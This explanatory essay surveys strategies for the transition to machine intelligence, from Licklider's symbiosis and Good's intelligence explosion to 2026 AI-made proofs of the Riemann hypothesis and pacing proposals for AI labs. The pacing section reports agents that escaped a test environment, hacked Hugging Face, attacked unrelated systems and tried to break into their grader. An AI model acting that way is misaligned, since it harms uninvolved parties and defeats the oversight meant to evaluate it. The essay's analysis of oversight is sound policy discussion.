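# Slowing AI, enhancing humans or merging with machines: strategies for the transition to machine intelligence

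## The proposals and the test of continuity

Strategies for the transition to machine intelligence are proposals for what people should do as machines come to rival and then surpass the human mind at intellectual work. People could hold the machines back, make themselves more intelligent, merge with machines, or let machines develop as humanity's successors. Scientists were already discussing most of these options in the early 1960s, when a leading program proved theorems in plane geometry about as fast as a high-school student.

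Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work a skilled person can do. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Mark Gubrud introduced the term, and Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, coined it again independently in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. Researchers still disagree about how to define it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists several definitions, including one often used in surveys of experts, which is a machine that could carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult across ten abilities, including reasoning, memory and perception. On this measure, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025. Models of that generation were strong on knowledge but very weak at storing long-term memories. Because their abilities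 were so uneven, AI is unlikely to become "general" on any one day.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defines it more strictly, as a system more capable than large organizations of people. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its developers or users intend. This is difficult partly because the aims are hard to state. For example, a machine told to satisfy human preferences might alter people's brains so that they wanted whatever was easiest to supply. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) takes this example from earlier work on machine ethics.

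The transition period is the time from when AI first rivals people at important intellectual work to when it plainly surpasses them at nearly all of it. Genewein and colleagues think machines may overtake people through a series of large changes rather than in a single step. With a single step, people would have to do all their preparing beforehand. They estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, that spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result threefold. The product, rounded down, is tenfold yearly growth in effective computing power. The transition period does not depend on further breakthroughs. AI systems have already constructed a proof about the equations of fluid flow and rewritten a 500,000-line program in another language in under two weeks. If the cost of running a fixed job falls fourfold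 a year, a job that needs a billion dollars of computation today will need about a thousand dollars' worth in ten years.

During such a period people lead at some tasks and machines at others, and the boundary keeps moving. Decisions to hand over work are then hard to reverse. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that the more decisions a society leaves to AGIs, the harder the AGIs will be to replace. They also argue that while people must still supply half the insight in AI development, automating the rest can at most double its speed. Once people supply only a hundredth, automation can increase the speed up to about a hundredfold. Development could therefore speed up mildly for years and then very sharply. Political institutions adapt slowly by comparison. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, notes that AI models could hardly produce one sensible line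 of code four years earlier and now write most of the leading AI firms' software.

### From symbiosis to the singularity

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012) records that as early as 1951 Alan Turing expected thinking machines to soon outstrip human powers and eventually take control. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist Licklider (1960) offered a plan for the time before that happened. He had tracked his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by finding information, converting measurements into comparable form and plotting graphs. He proposed that computers do this clerical work, fast enough to keep up with a person's thinking, while people supplied the hypotheses and criteria and judged the results. He took the word symbiosis from biology, where it describes relationships like that of the fig tree and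 the wasp that pollinates it, which cannot live without each other.

Licklider conceded that machines alone would one day dominate thinking, but only after a "fairly long interim" of partnership between people and computers. A study group for the US Air Force had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be "10 or 500". He admitted that his evidence was a sample of one, and his argument depends on people and machines having different talents. Once machines can also frame hypotheses, keeping a person in the pair needs a justification other than efficiency.

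The statistician I. J. Good thought machines might quickly overtake humans. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he imagined engineers building a machine with only the potential of a small lizard, then, at far greater cost, one with the potential of a baby, and then, for a little more money, a baby Newton. They would educate it, teach it how it was built and ask it to design something better. He guessed this would happen in 1978. If machine intelligence turned out to have a ceiling, he thought the main hope for explosive progress would lie with "specially bred men and women", who might then find a way past it.

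Three years later, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opened with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) quoted this argument at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Popular quotations of the passage, including Gizmodo's, sometimes stop just before the proviso and so omit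 the whole problem of alignment.

The premises do not quite establish that an intelligence explosion would occur. Even if a machine can design a better one, each improvement may be harder than the last, and Genewein and colleagues observe that in finite systems friction typically turns runaway growth into an S-shaped curve. Nobody knows at what level growth would flatten. This matters less to the choice of strategy than it might seem, because if growth flattened only well above human ability, people would be in much the same position as if it had continued.

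Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: a computer that "wakes up", a large network that does so, an interface so intimate that its user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He contrasted artificial intelligence with what he called intelligence amplification, which strengthens people through networks and interfaces. He thought amplification was probably easier, since it builds on brains that already work. His suggested projects ranged from chess tournaments for human-computer teams to slow brain links for stroke victims. He had hoped that amplification would also be safer, but he was not convinced. Amplified individuals might form a sinister elite, and they would retain a competitiveness shaped by millions of years of evolution, whereas a mind built from scratch might be more benign. He also doubted that anyone could stop the development of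 superhuman intelligence, because each advance in automation gives such an advantage that banning it only ensures that someone else gets there first.

### Four answers

In 2015 Sotala and Yampolskiy sorted the many proposals into actions by society, external constraints on an AGI (such as sealing it off from the outside world) and internal constraints, meaning goals and designs that make it safe from within. They divided the societal proposals into doing nothing, integrating AGIs into society, regulating research, enhancing human capabilities and relinquishing the technology. A later map, *Four visions of Transformative AI success*, covers AIs that help people, AIs that act on their own judgement, "supercharged" human brains, and not building the technology at all. The two group some proposals differently. For example, copying a brain into a computer counts as human enhancement in the 2015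 survey and as autonomous AI in the later map. But the same few ideas recur, and they can be reduced to four answers.

The first proposal is to slow AI development. Pacing lets AI capabilities advance only as fast as safety work keeps up, while a halt bans development beyond a set level for a fixed or open-ended time. Sotala and Yampolskiy supported regulation, mainly because they thought an arms race was one of the worst possible scenarios. They did not think relinquishment was viable because they knew of no case in which humanity had permanently given up such a general technology. Some people in the industry have since advocated slowing down. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who hopes for voluntary slowdowns until shared safety standards exist.

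Augmentation would instead raise the intelligence of biological humans, mainly by genetic or medical means. *Four visions of Transformative AI success* distinguishes two hopes for it. One is that augmentation would be a stepping stone, producing smarter people who solve alignment and then work out what to do next. The other is that it would be an end state in which enhanced people remain the leading minds, which would require much greater enhancement. Neurons are slow and a brain has a limited number of them, so this version would also need a way to stop others from building much more capable minds in silicon.

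Integration joins human and machine thinking. It includes the kind of shared work Licklider described, as well as brain-computer interfaces, which read signals from the brain, write signals to it, or both. Its most radical form is whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain detailed enough to think as that brain did. Sotala and Yampolskiy considered emulation the most promising kind of human enhancement, because software is easier to record, alter and speed up than tissue. They expected it to provide little more than extra time, since machines designed from scratch would probably outperform emulated people eventually. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis objected to merging on the grounds that the electronic part of any hybrid would soon dwarf the biological part, leaving a mind barely distinguishable from a pure machine.

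Or people could let machines surpass them. In a mild version, which the economist Robin Hanson has defended, humans and AGIs live under common laws and humanity in effect retires on its property. Sotala and Yampolskiy doubted that the law would hold once humans had negligible power, and cited Britain's working horses, whose number fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than two million by 1924. The horses could have kept their jobs at a low enough wage, but that wage would not have covered their feed. In the strong version, replacement is acceptable or even welcome. De Garis argued that it would be better for more intelligent beings to take humanity's place, and *Four visions of Transformative AI success* lists Rich Sutton and Jürgen Schmidhuber among the AI researchers who expect a successor species and find that acceptable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom replies that more intelligent successors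 would not necessarily be more valuable, since they might not be conscious and might care about nothing that people prize.

People with opposed strategies can all call for "accelerating", because the word can mean speeding up people, through augmentation or machine help, or speeding up AI, which widens the gap people would have to close. Speeding up people may also speed up AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that better problem-solvers will find dangerous technologies easier to build, so enhancement could bring AGI closer. Bostrom is at least explicit about what to accelerate. His "differential technological progress" means holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up those that reduce their hazards, though it is harder to tell which are which. Better communication networks, for example, might give an AGI more machines to seize, or might be more resilient to attack.

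### Continuity and its three parts

These proposals differ so much that comparing them requires a common test. The test used here is continuity with human knowledge, which has three parts. Comprehension means that living people, even if only some specialists, can follow, check and use new results. Inheritance means that future minds retain what humans know and value. Direction means that people still choose which questions to pursue and what to do with the answers. None of the authors above uses this division, which is a device for this comparison.

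Each part has a forerunner in the early texts. Licklider wrote in passing that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", which is a large concession about direction. Good suggested in a note to the 1962 essay that a machine has made a judgement when its designers do not fully understand the logic of its decision, which comes close to defining machine judgement as a failure of comprehension. Vinge's best hope was inheritance, in which humans would become their own successors and much of what they value, such as knowledge and memory, need never be lost.

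Suppose researchers ask an AI system for a cure for a fatal disease, and it designs a drug that works in trials, but no biologist can explain why. Direction survives, because people chose the question and will decide what to do with the answer. Inheritance can survive too, as long as later systems preserve medical knowledge and still care whether patients live. Comprehension is lost in part, because doctors can test and use the drug but can't follow how it works, so they will struggle to predict when it might stop working or what else the same principle could treat. Few patients would refuse the drug for that reason, and there would have to be a very good reason to adopt a strategy that gave up such cures to protect comprehension.

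One reason might be that human direction can weaken afterwards. Yampolskiy once proposed asking a confined AGI only questions that a person could in principle answer unaided, such as which of two candidate cancer treatments to pursue first. The machine would then save time without giving answers that people could not have reached themselves. The unexplained drug breaks that rule, and doctors who accept it have fewer grounds for challenging the next recommendation. Sotala and Yampolskiy relay a similar worry about APACHE, a much simpler program that gives doctors medical advice. As trust in it grows, doctors may come to follow its recommendations automatically and find them hard to challenge, until the program in effect dictates clinical decisions without anyone having decided that it should.

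## Whether people can still follow machine-made knowledge

Doctors who used the unexplained drug would be unsure why it worked and whether it would keep working. In mathematics, however, a computer can settle whether a proof is correct, so any remaining doubt is about understanding it. During 2026, AI systems proved several famous theorems, and people could confirm the proofs before they could explain them.

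After a machine produces a result, someone checks it, and people then shorten it, explain it, teach it and use it in their own work. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the UCLA mathematician Tao (2026) reaches a similar sequence by starting with the goal of solving as many problems as possible and amending it wherever it would reward the wrong thing. His sequence ends with results entering the textbooks, with each theorem given its best proof instead of its first. He thinks this last stage is the slowest and most valuable.

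Each step can fail. Machines can write fluent proofs that are wrong, and a checker can approve a valid proof of the wrong statement. Shortening a proof may remove detours that would have shown readers why the direct route works. Explanations can also be too smooth. When a person writes a proof, signs such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma usually show readers where the hard parts are and where to slow down. Tao finds that AI systems often dwell on trivial points and hurry past the new idea, and that heavy polishing can make a text "easy to read and hard to learn from". Later steps fail because there are too few people to do them. A public database of problems posed by Paul Erdős already holds dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert has volunteered to vouch for.

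Checking a proof is different from understanding it, because a proof checker only tests whether each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It gives the same result for a proof built on a beautiful idea as for a million lines of case analysis. Someone who relies on that result knows that the theorem is true, but not which assumptions were essential or whether the method would solve a similar problem.

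Checking can still help a person understand. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) describes an attempt to prove that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers. Fukui is a forensic psychiatrist who had never used Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. When he translated his sixty-page argument into Lean with AI agents, he had to write down a claim he had passed over. He had shown that certain polynomials were not perfect squares, but he needed to know that their values were never squares. For example, the polynomial t² + 1 is not a perfect square, but its value at t = 0 is 1, which is a square number. Having to write the claim down made the mistake impossible for him to overlook, although the checker did not find it for him.

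### The Riemann hypothesis, step by step

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function. For numbers s greater than 1, this function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ and so on, and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers. According to the hypothesis, all the function's zeros have real part 1/2, apart from those at the negative even numbers. If so, the primes would be spread very evenly, and the error in the standard estimate of how many primes lie below x would never be much larger than √x.

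Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, plus a four-page note. Fukui recounts that Alpöge wrote no paper because he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument and did not want to post an enormous unreadable document. Alpöge first said a written version would run to over 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called this figure a joke and that the real one was about 60,000. At this stage readers had a claim and a few hints about the older method he had tried to adapt.

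The number of lines is a poor guide to how hard a proof is to understand, because machine-written Lean is very long. In September Anthropic published a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Claude wrote in 11 days. Mathematicians had understood the theorem's proof since the 1990s, when the two papers containing it filled one issue of a journal.

Certifying the proof took about a day. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities reported four checks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which belongs to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the files without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers accepted the proof, including two that have themselves been proved unable to accept a false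 proof.

People had to understand the statement to vet it, and they did so years before the proof existed. Fukui describes how Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed that an early version depended on the value Lean assigns to the zeta function at s = 1, where the function is really infinite. Nobody had chosen that value, and if it had happened to be zero, the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. The current statement excludes s = 1.

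Certification allowed readers to rely on the result. Mathematicians had proved many theorems on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis was true, and these now held outright. But they had gained very little insight. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Buzzard telling a newspaper that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a version of the proof that is about 76,000 lines long, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein (2026) records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it proves the same five theorems and passed every check the next day. Sernau also posted an edition meant for reading, which is about four times as long as the compact one, so the shortest text was evidently not the clearest. A small group could divide up and study the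 compact version, and the later written accounts build on it, but shortening the proof did not in itself explain why the theorem is true.

Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, had started explaining the proof even earlier. He posted a 164-page guide the day after the release and a 265-page one the day after that, both written with the help of AI. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality about a weighted sum over powers of primes. It then reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. Readers could see how the theorem would follow from the central part, but had to trust the computer that the central part was true.

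At the end of the month Liu (2026), in *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, filled in the rest in about 700 pages that rely only on published mathematics and never on the Lean files. Liu's introduction makes the strategy fairly clear. Let R(x) be the amount by which a certain weighted sum over primes up to x exceeds its expected value. If R(x) never rises much above 1/√x, no zero can have real part greater than 1/2, and a known symmetry then rules out zeros on the other side. To bound R(x), the proof builds a large family of highly symmetric functions and estimates in two ways the volume that they span. R(x) appears in the upper estimate, multiplied by the length m of a chain of constructions. Comparing the estimates gives, after rescaling,

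m · R(x) ≤ E(x),

where the error E(x) can be made to grow more slowly than any chosen power of x. Since m is about √x, dividing by m gives the bound. According to Fukui, Alpöge credits Claude with choosing a chain of that length. A reader of the Lean certificate could not have known that this choice mattered, whereas a reader of Liu's introduction can see that the square root in the answer comes from it.

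This is real comprehension, though still only of the outline. The same is true of *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), posted on 2 December, which gives a short derivation but does not derive the main arithmetic bound. Liu thanks AI systems for help with drafting, reasoning and auditing, so we cannot tell from the 700 pages how many people have understood them.

Teaching has also begun. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne discuss the proof. Three days after the certification, three mathematicians proposed an open online collaboration, partly to produce a human-readable proof. Fukui uses the term "understanding debt" for the gap between knowing that the theorem is true and knowing why it is true. He argues that mathematicians must close this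 gap because "methods only travel through minds".

That may be wrong. On 29 November, nine days after the release, Liu and the AI company Axiom Math each posted a proof extending the result to a wider class of zeta functions. They used the same overall strategy but carried it out quite differently. Some people were involved, but machines may have done much to spread the method. If so, the spread of a method is no longer a sign that anyone understands it.

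### Results that people absorbed faster

In July 2026 an AI-assisted result raised the opposite problem, because it was very easy to check but still baffling. The Jacobian conjecture held that if a map given by polynomials can be undone near every point, it can be undone everywhere. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed by computer a three-dimensional counterexample that Alpöge had announced the same day. Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the counterexample.

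The map fits on three lines. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, notes that its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches volume near a point, is −2 everywhere, so the map can be undone locally. But it sends the three points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same place, so no one can recover the starting point from the result. A student could check this by hand and still find it a "massive miracle", as Tao puts it. The determinant of a polynomial map of this degree could have 1,329 non-constant coefficients, and here all of them vanish, although a general polynomial of degree seven has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

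Others soon found a geometric explanation. Tao rewrote it as an exercise for himself, using little algebraic geometry and as few unexplained coincidences as he could. He moved the problem to an equivalent space, inside five dimensions, where the map has a more natural description. He acknowledged that some surprises remained. He had no doubts that the example was correct, so the exercise was useful only for making it look less like an accident.

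One of the 377 results that OpenAI announced on 6 October was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Experts also worked through this proof quickly, within two weeks, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). One of them, Alexander Dunn, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". It used techniques that he and Maksym Radziwiłł had pioneered, which presumably helped. Machine-made results seem easiest to understand when people have already developed most of the ideas behind them.

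People did understand and build on an earlier machine result. Claude, asked to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, found instead that more than two-thirds of the zeta function's zeros lie on the predicted line and are "simple", meaning that they do not coincide with other zeros. According to Anthropic, Alpöge and Ralph Furman examined the work to understand it and relate it to earlier research. They posted a paper in August. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites a new proof by Lamzouri from September and a slight improvement by Knausgård, to 67.35%, from October. Tao had warned that mathematics was moving from scarce proofs to abundant ones, which would pile up faster than people could digest them. People digested this result quite quickly, but in November machines produced the full proof, which put every zero on the line and left only the part about simplicity as new.

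Some critics deny that an unreadable derivation is a proof. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that people must be able to share and understand a proof, and that it must give them insight. They point out that mathematicians' proofs are often incomplete and rely on background the community shares. That is good evidence that proofs serve as communication, but it doesn't show that a complete, checked derivation fails to establish its theorem. Human mathematics also contains proofs that no single person has followed, such as the original classification of finite simple groups, which is spread over hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors. The November argument was new in that there may have been parts of it that no one had understood.

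Tao proposes the more practical standard that authors should publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted a similar rule. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its program committee observes that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Every submission must now include a video in which an author explains the work. Authors may use AI, but they may submit at most five papers, and the conference makes submissions public with the authors' names. Its list showed 1,665 submissions in November, compared with about 800 for each of the two previous editions.

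A video takes little effort to make and little time to review. It may well deter people who have no idea what their paper contains. But it is a weak test of whether authors can explain their work, since they can rehearse a script that an AI wrote and nobody can question them during a recording. It also can't show whether they could develop the idea further. A live examination would test more, but holding 1,665 of them would require many examiners.

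### What experts gain and lose

Games give a longer record of what people learn from superhuman machines. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2023) tried to extract new ideas from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They looked for directions in its internal activity that separated the lines of play it preferred from inferior ones. They tested whether such a "concept" could be taught by training a weaker version of the program on example positions and checking whether it did better on new ones. They tested whether the concept was new by comparing it with patterns in human games.

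Four top grandmasters then attempted positions chosen to illustrate the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new positions of the same kind. All four scored better the second time. The sample is very small, and practice alone could explain some of the gain. Still, the result suggests that people can learn from a machine that can't explain itself in words, at least when researchers select the examples. The researchers discarded any concepts that a weaker program could not learn, so the experiment doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people can't learn.

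*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves made by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. It used a superhuman program to compare the chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's own choice, which involved generating 58 billion alternative patterns of play. Players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that nobody had played before, and those new moves became better. The study can't show what would have happened without the programs, so other changes may have contributed, but copying the programs' openings would not obviously explain the increase in novelty.

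In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting growths. They compared colonoscopies done without the tool in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

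This study was observational, so differences in workload or patients may explain part of the decline. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill. If the effect is real, it may differ from the one in Go because of when people use the machine. Professional Go players study with a program but have to play without it, so they keep practising. The doctors had the tool while they worked. People may therefore keep more of their understanding by using a machine as a teacher rather than a constant assistant, though two such different studies are weak evidence for a general rule.

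### How a society could stop renewing its knowledge

Individual losses could add up to a worse loss for the whole community. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model a community whose members need both general knowledge, which everybody shares, and knowledge of their particular case to make good decisions. Each kind is more valuable when combined with the other. People who make the effort to learn about their own case also add a little to the shared knowledge. For example, a doctor puzzling over one patient may notice something useful about the disease.

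In the model, AI gives advice about particular cases, so it replaces human effort. Suppose, for illustration, that an hour of study takes a doctor 2 units of effort, improves her own decisions by 5 units and gives her colleagues 3 units of value. She studies, because 5 exceeds 2. With a good AI adviser, the hour improves her decisions by only 1, so she stops, although the total benefit of 4 would still exceed the effort. Her colleagues do the same. Nobody renews the shared stock of general knowledge and it goes out of date, which makes studying even less worthwhile, because effort is most useful when general knowledge is rich. If people cut their effort readily enough and the advice is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually disappears, even though everyone still receives excellent personal advice.

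More accurate AI can therefore leave people worse off in the long run, and in the model the best level of accuracy may be below the highest available. Better ways of pooling what people learn, by contrast, always raise welfare and make collapse less likely. Rewarding the doctor for the 3 units she gives her colleagues should help for the same reason.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that only human effort adds to general knowledge. The proofs of 2026 are general knowledge, and machines produced much of it. If machines keep adding to that knowledge and people can draw on it, the downward spiral need not start. People would instead lose comprehension, because general knowledge would be full of things that nobody had worked through.

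*AI and the problem of knowledge collapse* (Peterson, 2024) describes a different mechanism, in which AI makes mainstream knowledge cheaper to get but neglects rare and unusual knowledge. People who rely on AI gradually lose sight of what it neglects. In the paper's standard simulation, making AI-generated content 20% cheaper leaves public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than with no discount. The effect weakens if people notice in time that rare knowledge is valuable and keep paying for it. Neither model estimates how likely a collapse is in practice, which would require evidence about how much people actually cut back on learning.

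### Enhanced people could be as hard to follow

People can also lose the ability to follow new science without any superhuman machine being involved. Ted Chiang's short story *Catching Crumbs from the Table*, published in *Nature* in 2000, is written as an editorial in a scientific journal. No one has submitted original research to the editors for twenty-five years. "Metahumans", whose parents had them enhanced before birth, do all the leading science and share their findings directly from brain to brain. Ordinary journals get only simplified translations.

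In this story, ordinary scientists have turned to interpreting metahuman work. Some study metahuman texts, some reverse-engineer metahuman devices, and some survey metahuman research sites from a distance. They benefit from new medicines and materials, like the patients who take the unexplained drug. Humanity in a broad sense still understands its science, because metahumans are descended from humans, but most living people don't.

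The story shows that the idea of "smarter humans" leaves open who would be enhanced and whether they would go on writing for everyone else, though as fiction it can't show that enhancement would turn out this way. A small rise in intelligence might only add some unusually good colleagues, who would still publish, teach and answer questions. Chiang's metahumans are far more intelligent than that, and because they have a private means of communication, they have little reason to explain themselves. The editors in the story hope for a treatment that would let adults gradually raise their intelligence until they could read the metahumans' work themselves, but they doubt that metahumans would take much interest in developing it.

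## Slowing the machines: pacing and halting

When machines make discoveries faster than people can absorb them, the most direct remedy is to slow the machines. For years most of those asking for this worked outside the leading AI companies. An open letter in March 2023 called on laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, and none of them did. Later that year Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed rules for pausing. Developers would test every model for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop certain kinds of work, other developers would stop related work, and all would resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. In September 2026 the head of a leading laboratory also asked for a slowdown.

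### Amodei's three steps

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on AI companies, including his own, to improve their models more slowly. He had seen little sense in the 2023 proposal because it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any serious degree, so studying their alignment seemed to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can do both, so researchers can learn a great deal from them. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if slowing down gave them "even an extra year or two" to work on alignment before models reached critical levels of capability.

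One problem with this argument is that better models make better research subjects, so the reasoning that counted against waiting in 2023 could count against it again next year. Anyone who prefers to wait now must also believe that the danger is about to grow faster than researchers' understanding.

Amodei gave two reasons for thinking so. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI agents got out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents attacked systems that had nothing to do with their task, gave themselves up when that helped the swarm, and tried to break into the program that graded their work. It injured no one and did little economic damage, but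 Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

As a first step, he wants each company to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. Evaluators from groups such as METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess the training process as well as the finished models. Without these checks, no company could confirm that its rivals were slowing down. Anthropic committed to this step on its own. *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) describes evaluators with desks, badges and company laptops who can publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control.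 Anthropic may redact passages for security, legal or commercial reasons or to protect other parties' confidential information, but the evaluators may say publicly when a redaction mattered.

Amodei compares evaluators at AI companies to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that those supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties on the bank. An evaluator at Anthropic can report a broken promise but can't punish it. The company might still lose customers and recruits if enough outsiders read the reports and care.

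The second step is for companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. According to Parekh, Amodei wants voluntary standards as well as regulation that covers every frontier laboratory in the United States, so that none of them loses business by being careful. He prefers to regulate through capability checkpoints. For example, if a model can defeat the usual sandboxes (sealed environments for running untrusted software), its developer would need to certify certain alignment properties before releasing it. He thinks companies could game limits on inputs, such as training compute, more easily than these checkpoints.

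A checkpoint depends on what a model can do, regardless of how its developer achieved it. That is an advantage, but it makes the tests very important, and the agents in July had tried to hack their tests. They had also escaped from a test environment, where a rule about releases might not have applied.

Companies may need legal permission to coordinate, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. An article in Lawfare argues that uncertainty about these laws, justified or not, already discourages laboratories from working together on safety, and that the problem is most severe for a coordinated pause. Amodei suggests an antitrust waiver.

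The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, above all China's. Parekh lists four measures that Amodei would seek. Amodei considers a ban on using AI to make biological weapons feasible. A global standards body could test models before release, but giving it real power would be hard. He thinks a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modelled on the SALT agreements that capped American and Soviet nuclear missiles, is barely possible, and a full pause is unlikely any time soon. Meanwhile, he would deny China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, because American companies can slow down only as far as their lead allows.

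These aims conflict to some extent. China's government has less reason to accept limits from countries that are denying it chips. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies*, a reply to an earlier essay by Amodei, argues that risks on this scale need a body with legitimacy beyond any one coalition. It proposes that the United Nations General Assembly start work on verification before the next major leap in capability. One expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks that slowing the race could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties, under which inspectors could at least count missile silos.

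### What companies and governments did

The essay appeared on Saturday 12 September, and by that night, Parekh reports, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly endorsed the idea. Reece (2026), in *Pacing the frontier*, quotes the reply from OpenAI's Sam Altman, who said that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at the company in recent weeks and promised evaluators the same employee-like access. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had dissented two days earlier. The American and Chinese governments left the matter to the companies at first.

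The US government had been readier to intervene in June. Parekh recounts that, shortly after Amodei asked it to block dangerous AI, the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's models too. The decision was based on a report of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, which outside experts said would work on every frontier model. So the government can stop a model very suddenly, but it had no settled rule about when to do so.

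At the end of September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on "Super Intelligence". It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight and says the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding. For now, the accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Its measures are about supervision and would slow a company only if an auditor or a board objected and prevailed. The White House separately set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

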